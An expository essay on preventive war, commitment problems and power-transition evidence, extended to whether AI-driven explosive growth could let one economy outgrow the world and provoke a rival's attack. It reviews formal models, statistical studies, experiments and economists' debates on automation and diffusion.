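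The political scientist Matthew Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, illustrates the difference between economic growth and military threat with Japan and West Germany in the 1980s. Both grew quickly relative to the United States, but they built neither nuclear weapons nor powerful armed forces, and Washington never considered them a military threat. Iran's economy was, if anything, falling behind, yet an Iranian bomb would have transformed its position. Kocher concluded that an American preventive war against China was unlikely. China had been a nuclear power since 1964, and he thought it would need decades to build a navy able to operate worldwide. The United States would see the buildup and could deter it.

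Later events have weakened that last prediction, since China has openly built the world's largest navy by number of ships. The threat of war deters visible armament only when the war would be worth fighting, and against a nuclear power it rarely is. The United States also let the Soviet Union and then China build their first nuclear weapons, and Levy counts both as cases where a state in relative decline did not attack. A state can therefore arm openly if stopping it would be worse for its rival than accepting the build-up. Debs and Monteiro's argument works best for weaker states whose programmes a stronger state could destroy with little harm to itself.

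### When the rising state attacks first

In the models so far, a rising state has no reason to attack, because its position improves if it waits. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, describe an exception. A dominant state can often control the terms on which a weaker one gets raw materials, credit and markets, but it can't credibly promise not to use that control to take a share of what the weaker state produces. The weaker state therefore invests less than it otherwise would, so peace, like war, destroys value. If peace destroys more than war would, no deal exists that both sides prefer to fighting.

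Suppose investing an amount *I* produces output worth 2√*I*. A state that keeps all of its output does best to invest 1, producing 2 for a gain of 1. In the model, a weaker state under pressure keeps a share of its output that depends on its chance of winning a war. If that chance is 0.2, it invests only 0.04 and produces 0.4. The two states together then gain 0.36, which is 0.64 less than they could have gained in peace. If the chance is 0.8, it invests 0.64 and the joint gain is 0.96, a loss of only 0.04. The weak challenger therefore has more reason to fight than the strong one, even though it is more likely to lose. It also can't count on better odds later if the dominant state is holding back the growth that would improve them.

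Monteiro and Debs apply the model to Japan in 1941. Japan's economy had grown from 15 percent of the size of the American economy in 1929 to 23 percent in 1940, but it depended on the United States for much of its oil. In July 1941 Japan moved south towards the resources of Southeast Asia, and the United States responded with a complete oil embargo. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December. Monteiro and Debs don't claim that economics was the only cause, and their model leaves out much, including Japan's long war of conquest in China. They expect the commitment problem to be worse where the weaker state has no large sphere of influence and where international rules do little to restrain the dominant state. Trade institutions such as the World Trade Organization can help by making it harder to single out one country.

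Levy reads the same attack as a preventive war by a country that expected to decline. Both descriptions are accurate, because Japan had gained on the United States over the previous decade and expected to lose ground once its oil ran out. Whether a state counts as rising or declining can depend on the years considered. An embargo can also turn a rising state into a declining one, and any policy meant to slow a rival's growth carries the same risk.

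### A motive rather than a type of war

Levy prefers the term *preventive motivation* to "preventive war", and limits it to the fear of losing relative military power. This motivation can contribute to a war alongside territorial disputes or domestic politics, but he can't think of any war for which it was sufficient on its own. The correction seems sensible, since the models leave out other causes.

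The motivation for preventive war is stronger when a government expects the shift in power to be large and permanent and expects its rival to exploit it. In the mid-1930s the British government thought that Germany's gains would be temporary, which Levy considers the critical reason for its policy of appeasement. The motivation is weaker when a state has other ways to protect itself or would be exposed to third countries after a costly war. Levy also points out that measures of economic output can miss the shifts that governments fear most. Japan attacked Russia in 1904 partly because the Trans-Siberian railway would let Russia bring far more force to East Asia, a change that would hardly have shown up in a comparison of national income.

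Political leaders may also be less patient than the states in the models. An elected leader suffers the political damage from a war now but leaves the decline to a successor. If war destroyed a fifth of the value, a government that discounted the future by 20 percent a year would fight over a rival's climb from 0.4 to 0.8 only when the climb took about a year. But leaders of declining states may be more willing to fight because people tend to take larger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain.

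States may also choose war without any shift in power. Powell shows that a state may prefer to fight if deterring its rival indefinitely would cost more than trying to remove the threat. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. A long and expensive technology race could likewise tempt either side to fight, even if neither pulled ahead.

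### Where AI-driven growth would fit

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's reasons for war to the period before one state develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It puts more weight on the commitment problem and concludes that the risk of "pre-emptive" war is significant. Most of that risk is of what would usually be called preventive war.

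AI-driven growth doesn't fit neatly into either of Debs and Monteiro's categories. It is partly endogenous, because companies and governments choose to build data centres. But they build them mostly to make money, so a leader that stopped would give up far more than a state that cancels a weapon, and a rival's threat would have to outweigh that loss. Data centres and power stations are hard to hide, but a leader can easily conceal better algorithms and the abilities of unreleased models. A rival might therefore see that the leader was investing heavily without knowing how close the investment was to producing results. That is closer to hidden armament than to visible armament, and it is the situation in which states strike on suspicion. If the rival also thought that a sudden leap was unlikely but would be enormous, it would face the kind of shift that *Preventive war and sovereign debt*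 found most dangerous.

The rising state would be the leader, but the model depends on each side's probability of winning a war, not on who is ahead. If war would destroy a fifth of the value at stake, a leader with an even chance of winning could still see that probability rise by 0.5, twice the threshold for preventive war, so a small lead doesn't rule out an attack by its rival. Nuclear weapons reduce the risk by making *d*, the share of value that war destroys, very large.

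The biggest difference is that the simple models divide a prize of fixed size. That is reasonable for territory or influence, but fast growth would make the prize larger. Suppose that AI would increase the prize from 1 to 10, that a war now would prevent this, that any war destroys a fifth of the prize, and that the leader's chance of winning rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The rival can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from fighting now. If it waits, it can still defend a share of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 by threatening war, and that share of the larger prize is worth 1.6. A rival that mainly wants to be rich should wait. But if the leader's chance of winning rises to 0.95, the share that the rival can defend falls to 0.04, worth 0.4, and fighting now becomes the better choice. For a rival that cares more about its security or influence, which growth doesn't multiply, a much smaller rise in the leader's chance of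 winning would be enough to make fighting now the better choice.

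## Does a faster shift in power make war more likely? The statistical record

Commitment-problem models imply that large, fast shifts in power are the most likely to lead to war. Political scientists have tested that idea, and older ones from power transition theory, against several centuries of wars. Accounts of their results often conflate three claims, that war is more likely when two states are roughly equal, when one overtakes the other, and when the ratio of their power changes quickly. These conditions don't always occur together, since two states can stay equal for decades and an overtaking can take half a century. A leader that pulls away from its rivals produces a fast shift without parity or overtaking, so the evidence about speed matters most for that case, but it is weaker than the evidence about parity or overtaking.

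### Overtaking matters more than parity

Houweling and Siccama's *Escalation to world war* (1992) restated a test they first published in 1988. The test extended Organski and Kugler's work from the few strongest states to every great power. They divided the years from 1816 to 1975 into eight periods of roughly twenty years and compared 119 pairs of great powers, using an index of capabilities that Doran helped build. They counted a pair as equal if the two states' shares of capability differed by no more than 20 percent.

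| Relative power of the two states | Pairs | Pairs that fought | Share that fought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 75 | 17 | 23% |
| Equal, no overtaking | 18 | 4 | 22% |
| Overtaking | 26 | 12 | 46% |

Equal pairs of states fought no more often than unequal ones. A stricter definition of equality didn't show a link between parity and war either. When the two states' shares had to be within 10 percent of each other, only one of the ten equal pairs fought. But war was twice as frequent when one state overtook the other. Among the three or four strongest states the difference was larger, with war in 8 of 17 overtakings and in 3 of the 19 other pairs.

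The effect of overtaking is probably smaller than the table suggests. When a state joined the list of great powers with a higher score than an existing member, Houweling and Siccama counted it as having overtaken that member. China joined in 1950, the year it entered the Korean War, so some of the overtakings associated with war may reflect when scholars began counting a state as a great power. The pairs are also no more independent of one another than those in *The War Ledger*. Houweling and Siccama called their own design rather primitive.

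They also tested Doran's critical points, where the trend in a state's share of power changes direction or pace. Among the strongest states, the state went to war in 11 of the 20 cases with a critical point and in none of the 16 without one. Critical points were thus more closely associated with war than overtaking was, which suggests that a change in the trend may matter more than the level of power. But more than half of the cases had a critical point, and a war can itself change the trend in a state's share of power.

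*Power Transitions and Great Power War from Westphalia to Waterloo* (Kim 1992) finds more support for the claim that parity makes war more likely. It covers 1648 to 1815, before the industrial growth that Organski thought his theory needed. Kim measured power by army size, population and naval strength, and added the support each side could expect from its allies. Raising the weaker side's strength from 15 percent of the stronger side's to full equality added about 34 percentage points to the estimated probability of war. The calculation leaves out every other term in the equation and gives even the most lopsided pair a 62 percent chance of war, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. Kim also counted only states with a large ocean-going navy, which left out Austria and Prussia, two states that did much of the fighting in this period.

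Including allies may explain why Kim found an effect of parity and Houweling and Siccama did not. A challenger too weak to match its rival alone can reach parity by finding allies. But causation could also run the other way. Governments that expect a war look for allies, so the weaker side may reach parity only because it is preparing to fight.

Indra de Soysa, John Oneal and Yong-Hee Park tested power transition theory in 1997 using both GDP and a broader index of capabilities. Fogg's (2009) MIT master's thesis, *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, reports that the theory explained war with either measure. This is some evidence that the older results don't depend on one set of figures.

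### Three answers about speed

Kim and Morrow's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992) used data on the great powers of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries and found that the rising state's growth rate had no effect on the probability of war. Their theory predicted this result because a rising state should press for concessions whenever it expects to get them, and a declining state that foresees the shift should grant them step by step, so grievances never accumulate. In their model, a predictable rise to 70 percent of a rival's strength has the same effect on these demands as a rise to 100 or 130 percent. War becomes more likely when both sides expect it to do them little harm, and a rising state is more willing to fight if it is dissatisfied and tolerates risk.

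They also argued that no government starts a war that it expects to be long and bloody, so big wars have to begin as small ones that other states join. Their modern examples are Austria's attack on Serbia and Germany's on Poland. If they are right, a test that counts pairs of great powers at war mixes the reasons a war began with the reasons it spread. Houweling and Siccama thought that wars spread when power is evenly distributed, because no state is strong enough to stop them. Britain and Russia warned Germany against attacking France in 1875, but Britain waited to give a similar warning in July 1914.

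In a 1997 dissertation, as Fogg summarises it, Carole Alsharabati concluded instead that slower transitions were more dangerous, because two states that spend longer near parity have more time for a quarrel to turn into a war.

Fogg, by contrast, found a higher risk of force when power shifted faster. The thesis covers nearly every pair of states in every year from 1821 to 2001, a total of 572,474 dyad-years. The two states began using force against each other in 616 cases, or 0.11 percent. Fogg measured speed as the average yearly change, in either direction, in the gap between the two states' shares of world capability over the previous five years. After controls for closeness in power, distance, alliances, type of government and diplomatic contact, the yearly risk was 6 to 8 percentage points higher for the fastest shift in the data than for the slowest. Few pairs come near the fastest.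 An increase of one standard deviation in speed adds only about 0.2 points, though that is still nearly twice the average risk.

| Study | What speed means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and Morrow | Growth rate of the rising great power | No effect |
| Alsharabati | Pace of the transition | Slower is more dangerous |
| Fogg | Yearly change in the gap between two states' shares of world capability | Faster is more dangerous |

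### Why the answers differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the definition of speed. On Fogg's main measure, a state that goes from 20 to 21 percent of world capability moves as far as one that doubles from 1 to 2 percent. Large states therefore make most of the fast shifts, and they fight more often anyway. Fogg controlled for the average size of the pair, which helps. But the effect disappeared when Fogg divided the shift by the pair's average power, which comes closer to comparing growth rates. This proportional measure also recorded the direction of the change, so fast closing and fast widening of the gap could have cancelled out. The thesis doesn't test the size of the proportional shift regardless of direction, which would be the closest match to Kim and Morrow's test.

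Risk per year also differs from risk per transition. If two states near parity run a 1 percent risk of war each year, their total risk would be about 40 percent over the fifty years that Germany and Britain would have needed to cross the range of parity. A pair that crossed it in two years would need a 22 percent risk each year to reach the same total. Fast transitions could therefore carry a higher risk of war per year, as Fogg found, and still carry a lower risk overall, as Alsharabati found.

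Preparations for war could also have produced part of Fogg's result. States that expect to fight recruit soldiers and raise military spending, and both count as capability. Fogg acknowledges the problem and replies that the link would still help predict wars. That is a fair answer for forecasting, but it doesn't show that a growth boom would have the same effect. The five-year window also ends in the year of the war, so some of the measured shift may be wartime mobilisation. Fogg's regression averages imply fighting in about 0.3 percent of cases, nearly three times the stated rate of outbreaks. The regressions may therefore include later years of wars already under way, which would make the problem worse.

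The studies also count different events. Fogg's "wars" include any use of force, so the list includes one between Britain and Germany in 1899 and one between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1958. A border clash can start for many reasons that have little to do with a government's fear of long-term decline.

Fogg's main measure can't distinguish widening gaps from closing ones, so it doesn't show whether a leader that is pulling away faces as much danger as one whose rivals are catching up. Two other analyses, both without controls, do separate them. When Fogg ranked all cases from the fastest-closing gap to the fastest-widening one, uses of force were most common at both ends. In a simple regression, pairs of states whose gap was widening fought more. This is weak evidence against the idea that a growing lead always reduces conflict, but strong states often use force against much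 weaker ones for reasons unrelated to the trend.

### The trouble with the index

Fogg's figures come from the Composite Index of National Capabilities (CINC), the most widely used measure of power in this field. It belongs to the Correlates of War project, a long-running collection of data on conflicts between states. CINC averages a state's share of the world total in six categories (military personnel, military spending, iron and steel production, energy use, total population and urban population). It can therefore give the same score to two countries that few generals would consider equally powerful. For example, a poor country with 20 percent of the world's people, 10 percent of its city dwellers, 15 percent of its soldiers and 5 percent of each of the other three scores 10 percent. A rich country with 4 percent of the people, 6 percent of the city dwellers, 5 percent of the soldiers,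 20 percent of the military spending, 12 percent of the steel and 13 percent of the energy use also scores 10 percent.

The index has a reasonable defence. Fogg points out that GDP makes Japan look formidable, although Japan spent only about 1 percent of its output on its armed forces for decades. But CINC greatly overstates the power of populous countries that are poor or badly organised. Fogg's list of wars between near-equals leaves out the 1962 war between China and India, because China's population and iron output put it far ahead in the index. Fogg thinks the same problem excluded the twentieth-century wars between China and Japan. The list also leaves out the Russo-Japanese War, partly because the method treats Russia as distant from Japan and counts its whole army, most of which was thousands of miles from the fighting.

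Such errors distort a test of speed more than a test of parity. During the Great Leap Forward, China's campaign of forced industrialisation that began in 1958, villagers produced large amounts of poor iron, which the index could record as a rapid rise in power. The index would be slow to register an economic boom driven by software, because better algorithms wouldn't raise a state's score until they showed up in energy use, steel or military budgets. It also ignores nuclear weapons, which affect the willingness to fight more than anything it includes.

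### Shifts that governments expect

Every test so far measures shifts that took place. In the commitment-problem models, a declining state may attack to prevent a shift it expects. If the war succeeds, the shift never happens, so the most dangerous shifts can be missing from the data. Other shifts never start because the rising state foresees an attack and holds back, or they happen peacefully because the declining state makes concessions. All of this would make fast shifts look safer than they are.

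*Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), by Bell and Johnson, addresses the problem by using a statistical model to forecast states' future power. The more a state's chance of winning a war was forecast to rise, the more likely the other state in the pair was to start one against it. This is the statistical result closest to the commitment problem, and it is compatible with Kim and Morrow's finding, since a fast-growing state may have little growth left and a slow-growing one may be about to speed up. However, leaders may have expected something quite different from what the model forecast.

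Fogg offers some indirect evidence on who attacks. In 146 uses of force between near-equal states that strongly influenced each other, the state that the Correlates of War coders labelled revisionist started 49 percent. In the 51 closest matches, the figure was 53 percent. A share of about half fits Levy's view that either side may start such a war. However, the coders labelled only states that fought, and in some clashes they labelled neither side revisionist.

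### What people do in experiments

Experiments avoid the problem of missing shifts because the researcher decides how far power moves. In *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015), Quek tested Fearon's two explanations separately in the laboratory. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict, but private information made no significant difference once power was shifting.

*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reports an experiment that varied the size of the shift. At a university in Nanjing, 230 participants played twenty rounds of a two-stage game. In each stage, a rising player offered a declining player part of 10 tokens, and the declining player could accept or fight. Fighting cost each side 5 tokens, and the winner took all 20 tokens from both stages. In the main version, the declining player's chance of winning was 80 percent in the first stage and 30 percent in the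 second. Fighting immediately was worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens, more than the 10 the rising player could offer, so theory predicts war every time. With a first-stage chance of 70 percent, fighting was worth only 9 tokens, and an offer of 9 should have kept the peace.

Declining players fought in the first stage in 56.6 percent of games with the larger shift and 41.0 percent with the smaller one. When the rising player could make a binding promise about the second stage, the rate was 44.3 percent. Both differences are in the direction theory predicts, but they are much smaller than predicted, since players should always fight when the shift is large and no promise is possible, and never fight in the other two cases. Some players probably preferred a safe 10 tokens to a gamble worth 11 on average, and others rejected offers that seemed unfair. Real thresholds for war are therefore likely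 to be much less sharp than the ones in Powell's formula.

Abbink and colleagues also found that fighting became less common when players could message each other before the game or kept the same partner throughout. When they raised the cost of fighting from 5 tokens to 9, preventive war almost disappeared as long as the rising player's first offer was large enough. This matches the formal models' prediction that destructive wars are hard to justify, and is the most encouraging result for relations between nuclear powers.

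In *Rising Power on the Mind*, Tingley asked 1,372 ordinary Americans about a dispute over a fictional island. Some read that the other country would become slightly more powerful, others that it would become much more powerful. Support for rejecting its demand for some American territory, and so risking conflict, was higher when the expected shift was large. The effect disappeared if the two countries would publicly commit to the new division. Such a promise is worthless in the formal models, but many people seem to expect governments to keep their word.

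In a second survey of 1,388 people, Tingley made the United States the rising power. Most respondents did not want to use their country's new strength to take more territory, and support for doing so was lower than support for resisting a rising rival. If government leaders felt the same way, a rising state's promises would be more reliable than the models assume, but its rival would still not believe them. However, respondents faced no consequences for their answers about an invented island, and leaders may think differently from the public.

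An earlier laboratory game by Tingley found that bargaining broke down more often when players expected to interact for longer, as the models predict.

In *War and Peace* (2025), Jiang, Villeval and colleagues had an established power and a rising power choose in each period between keeping the status quo and challenging the other. Conflict was most common when economic prospects were declining and least common when they were improving. An established power that expected growth was less likely to challenge in the early periods, and the rising power responded less aggressively. This supports the idea that a growing prize gives both sides a reason to wait, though it is less reassuring if only one of them expects to grow.

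### Twelve wars in sixteen cases

Public debate relies less on these studies than on a count by Graham Allison. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, the Harvard project behind the count, lists sixteen rivalries over five hundred years in which a major rising power threatened to displace a major ruling power, and twelve of them ended in war. The name refers to the ancient historian Thucydides, who is usually translated as blaming the war between Athens and Sparta on the rise of Athens and Sparta's fear of it, though some scholars doubt that translation.

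With sixteen cases, a war rate of 75 percent is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 50 to 90 percent. That range assumes a random sample, which these cases are not, because rivalries that led to a famous war are easier to find and remember than those that faded without one.

The count also lacks a comparison group. Houweling and Siccama cite Levy's figure of 64 wars between 1495 and 1975 with a great power on each side, or one every seven or eight years. Great powers in that period fought often, whether or not one of them was rising. Some of Allison's cases are also very long. One covers the wars between the Ottomans and the Habsburgs, the dynasty that ruled Austria and Spain, from 1526 to 1699. It would have been unusual for two neighbouring empires of that time to stay at peace for 173 years.

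The coding of several cases is debatable. The Belfer Center treats the Habsburgs as the rising power against France in the first half of the sixteenth century and as the ruling power against the Ottomans in the same century. It counts England's wars against the Dutch between 1652 and 1674, but adds that Dutch dominance survived them. Sweden's war against the Habsburgs was part of the Thirty Years' War, which had begun twelve years before Sweden joined. Portugal and Spain count as a peaceful case because they settled their colonial claims by treaty in 1494, but the case would count as a war if it started two decades earlier, because Portugal fought the Spanish kingdoms of Castile and Aragon for five years in the 1470s.

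The political scientist Joseph Nye objected that it is unclear what counts as a case. Britain let Prussia create a German empire in 1871 but fought that empire in 1914, which could count as one case or two. The choice of definition can change the result. Lebow and Valentino used a different one and found that power transitions were rare and mostly peaceful. The Belfer Center invites readers to propose more cases for its list and has published replies to common criticisms.

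Allison's sixteen cases are useful as histories, but their 75 percent war rate is a poor estimate of the risk of war between the United States and China. None of the rivalries since 1945 has ended in war, and nuclear weapons are an obvious reason. The cases also include no measure of how fast each challenger rose, so they can't show whether speed matters.

### From gaps of a few points to gaps of tens of points

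Almost all the power shifts in the historical data were slow. If a leader with a quarter of the world's capability outgrew everyone else only as fast as Germany outgrew Britain before 1914, its share would rise by about 0.8 percentage points in five years. If it grew 30 percent a year while the others grew 3 percent, its share would rise from 25 to about 52 percent in the same time, a shift more than thirty times as large. Monteiro and Debs call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare", so there is little evidence about shifts between these two speeds.

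Multiplying Fogg's estimate by thirty would be a mistake. The average pair in that data moved at less than 1 percent of the speed of the fastest, so the estimate for fast shifts depends on few observations. Many of those probably come from world wars and state collapses, where violence or breakdown moved the shares rather than economic growth. Historical results about parity and overtaking don't apply here either, because a leader that pulls away is moving away from parity.

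The methods used in these studies would miss much of a very fast shift in power. If one of two equal economies grew 30 percent a year and the other 3 percent, the faster one would leave the range of parity within about a year. With Houweling and Siccama's twenty-year periods, this would be counted the same as an overtaking that took the whole period. Even Fogg's five-year window would average the most dangerous year with four others.

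The experiments come closer to the right scale, since a player's chance of winning falls by 40 or 50 percentage points in one step. They are moderately good evidence that a very large shift would make an attack more tempting and that the prospect of a ruinous war would strongly discourage one, but we can't use them to estimate how likely an attack would be. Players in the Nanjing experiment also knew exactly when their odds would fall and by how much, which no government watching a rival's economy or AI laboratories could know.

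## How AI could let one economy pull away

One large economy has almost never outgrown another by tens of percentage points a year, in large part because workers are scarce. A country can save more and build more machines, but it can't quickly produce more workers to run them, so each new machine adds less than the last. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, might remove that limit. If software could do the thinking and robots the physical work, a country could spend its output on more labour, which would then produce more output.

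### Why growth might speed up with size

Suppose a dollar's worth of machines and robots produces 60 cents of output a year without human help. If a country reinvests half of its output and 5 percent of its machines wear out each year, its stock of machines and its output both grow by 25 percent a year (0.5 × 0.6 − 0.05). The economists Trammell and Korinek reviewed the research on full automation and concluded that self-replicating machines would raise growth dramatically under a wide range of assumptions.

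Automation alone wouldn't keep a lead growing. A country that automates first gains ground until the others automate too, but after that they all grow at 25 percent a year and their relative sizes stop changing. The gap keeps widening only if growth accelerates. That takes better technology, so that a dollar of machines yields 60 cents this year and 70 cents a few years later. A larger economy can pay for more research, and AI could do much of it, but new ideas tend to get harder to find.

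In the model that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) present in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, progress in one research field speeds up the others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere led to a singularity within six years, meaning that output in the model became infinite. No real economy can reach that point, so the result is best read as growth becoming too fast for the model to describe.

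### A lead that feeds on itself

Tom Davidson had already considered what such growth would mean for rival countries, in the August 2025 essay from Forethought. Each country's growth rate is proportional to its output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If output starts at *Y*₀ and a constant *k* sets the strength of the effect, output after *t* years is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

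If a country's annual growth rate is *k* times its output, and *k* is 0.02, two countries with outputs of 2 and 1 start out growing at ordinary rates of 4 and 2 percent a year. After 20 years the larger one produces 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 and the smaller one 1/(1 − 0.4) = 1.67, so the ratio of their outputs has risen from 2 to 6.

| Year | Larger economy | Its growth, % a year | Smaller economy | Its growth, % a year | Ratio |
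|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.33 | 6.7 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 1.67 | 3.3 | 6 |
| 24 | 50 | 100 | 1.92 | 3.8 | 26 |

Most of the divergence comes at the end. For the first ten years, the smaller country's government would see its rival growing about two to four percentage points faster. In year 25, the formula divides by zero and the larger economy becomes infinite. The smaller economy reaches an output of 2 that same year, which is where the larger one began, so it follows the same path 25 years later.

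The equation leaves out trade, copying and physical limits. It also doesn't describe the past very well. China's economy was far larger than Britain's in 1820, but Britain pulled away. Size helps only a country that can turn its output into research and automated labour, so when a country automates may at first matter more than its size.

### Half of the world's output

Davidson's essay considers several objections, starting with trade. If countries trade freely, they share the gains from growth, and the relevant unit is the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates, so if it tried to grow alone while everyone else traded, it would face a bloc three times its size and fall behind. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can leave the rest behind.

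Davidson thinks an AI leader could plausibly pull away from the rest of the world. He starts from the eightfold rise in Britain's share of world output. The ratio of American output to the rest of the world's is now 1 to 3. An eightfold rise would make it 8 to 3, giving the United States a little over 70 percent of world output. By the same calculation, China would go from about 20 percent to two thirds.

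The eightfold figure depends on counting from 1500. From 1700, British output grew only about 3.3-fold relative to the rest of the world's. The same multiple would raise the United States to 52 percent of world output, just over half. Adjusting for living costs lowers the American starting share to roughly 15 percent, and the result is then 37 percent. The industrial revolution is a single case involving a very different technology, so it supports little more than the claim that shares can change a lot.

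A bloc could start with more than half of world output. On Davidson's rounded figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5 percent, so losing any one of them would take the bloc below half. Its members would also have reason to distrust one another. If 51 of 100 equally rich people can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson answers that a shared ideology might hold the bloc together, that AI might make binding promises possible, and that a single country's government could stop part of the country from breaking away. The last answer is the strongest. With the other two, the commitment problem arises again, this time among allies.

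Dependence on foreign suppliers is a further obstacle. Without ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, the United States would have to rediscover years of engineering. Davidson considers a sudden break in trade that cuts everyone's output to a third and leaves the leader's share above half. If output doubled every year, the leader would recover in about 19 months. At 30 percent growth it would need just over four years, and at 3 percent about 37. The leader could therefore bear the loss only once its growth was already explosive, and it may need foreign chip machinery to reach that stage. Davidson thinks a gradual separation is more plausible, or a trade deal in which the leader gets the better terms because it could walk away.

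### Can the others copy?

Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. The leader has to discover new technology, whereas the others can buy it, take it apart or learn from what the leader publishes. He points out that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on American training techniques, and that OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of its performance.

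Physical production spreads technology further because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and American AI companies would earn a great deal by selling their services abroad. An AI might tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots, and those robots would then be in Germany. If several AI companies competed for the business, the German firms might keep most of the gains. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid sales that make the United States richer.

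Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is a group of American allies that extends today's export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian states. A small group that seized power in a coup and ran the government with obedient AIs might also try it.

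*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an AI race between two countries in which diffusion, such as copying, closes a fixed fraction of the capability gap each month. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the leader advances 10 steps a month, the follower would manage 6 alone, and copying closes a tenth of the gap each month. The gap stops growing at 40 steps, or four months of the leader's work, because copying then supplies the missing 4 steps a month. If the leader speeds up to 100 steps a month and the follower's own pace stays at 6, the gap settles at 940 steps, or 9.4 months. The lag can't exceed ten months, however fast the leader goes, as long as copying still closes a tenth of the gap each month.

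Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, doubts that rivals could keep up by copying. Engineers who take apart a rival's product work at human speed, so they might need months or years to reproduce something that AIs had designed in days, and by then it would be obsolete. Secrets would also stop leaking, because no human would hold the important ones and the AIs that did could be made not to reveal them. If progress ran at 100 times its normal speed, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress. Kokotajlo thinks that even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone else, unless the others attacked or blockaded it.

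Davidson agrees that spying would decline, but thinks far more technology spreads through sales and publication than through spying. He also expects the laggards to have strong AI of their own, or to rent the leader's, so copying would speed up along with invention. The two seem to disagree mainly about this, since a country whose AI was slightly worse might keep up, while one with no comparable AI would be far too slow. Whether laggards keep up also depends on how quickly robots and factories can multiply. Kokotajlo concedes that if the gains from better software ran out and the industrial boom then took many years, the laggards might catch up or come close.

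Davidson guesses that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI. A single company that started with $1 trillion in physical capital would need to double it every month for nine months to pass the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. He thinks this probably won't happen, but he later called it more plausible than he had first thought because AI might be well beyond AGI by the time the race began.

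A country could also make a temporary lead permanent by claiming energy in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that produced 90 percent of world output and claimed 90 percent of the solar system's energy would keep its share of output even after other countries had copied all its technology. Davidson leaves open whether a country could claim a share of that energy much larger than its share of output.

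### Weak links

All of this assumes that AI can do nearly everything. Many economists think that a few tasks that are hard to automate will limit the gains from automating the rest. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers, which invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

A standard formula shows how much weak links can limit growth. If tasks are poor substitutes for one another (an elasticity of substitution of one half), making a share *s* of the economy infinitely productive multiplies output by only 1/(1 − *s*). Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, so infinite software would raise GDP by only about 2 percent. Perfecting half of the economy would double output, and perfecting 90 percent would multiply it by ten. The largest gains come only with the last few tasks, which is why Jones expects growth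 to accelerate only after the vast majority of weak links are gone.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fitted a model of this kind to American data. They find that automation has helped mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, whose productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster. According to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), the model forecasts that AI will make output 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. A faster scenario, in which every kind of machine improves as quickly as computer chips have, reaches 13 percent growth by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then, on the view that automation will come sooner than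 Jones assumes.

A one-off gain of 4 percent would barely change the balance of power between the leader and a rival. But if the leader grew 13 percent a year while the rival grew 3 percent, the leader's economy would double in size relative to the rival's in under eight years.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, is the best-known advocate of a still lower estimate. He calculates the productivity gain by multiplying the share of tasks that AI can profitably take over by the cost saving on each. If AI took over 5 percent of the economy's tasks and cut their cost by 15 percent, productivity would rise by 0.75 percent in total. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) gives the reasons for using small numbers: only a limited share of tasks can be automated at a profit, and most of the measured savings come from tasks that are easy for AI. The weak point is the share of tasks, because it reflects what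 AI can do at one moment, while the argument for divergence is about AI that keeps taking over more tasks.

Weak links may also be temporary. Davidson and colleagues find that they don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a similar result even for tasks that depend heavily on one another, because data from automated tasks improve those tasks, help to automate others and never wear out. But in the short run, AI may transform a few sectors while human labour still dominates the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that, for AI research itself, AI must not only get smarter but also need less computing power to run, so that the same chips can host a growing number of automated researchers.

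Research also has a bottleneck, since a thousand researchers can't always split a problem a thousand ways. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, concludes that this bottleneck would probably delay a technological explosion rather than prevent one. The theory therefore leaves the timing very uncertain. Economists who expect a long wait have a good argument about how growth works today, but it is weaker against AI that could do the remaining tasks too.

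Power could shift quickly even if growth were slow. Jones warns that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring its risks sooner, because damaging one link can be enough to break the chain. An AI that excelled only at software could hack a financial system long before it doubled a country's GDP.

### What AI has done to output so far

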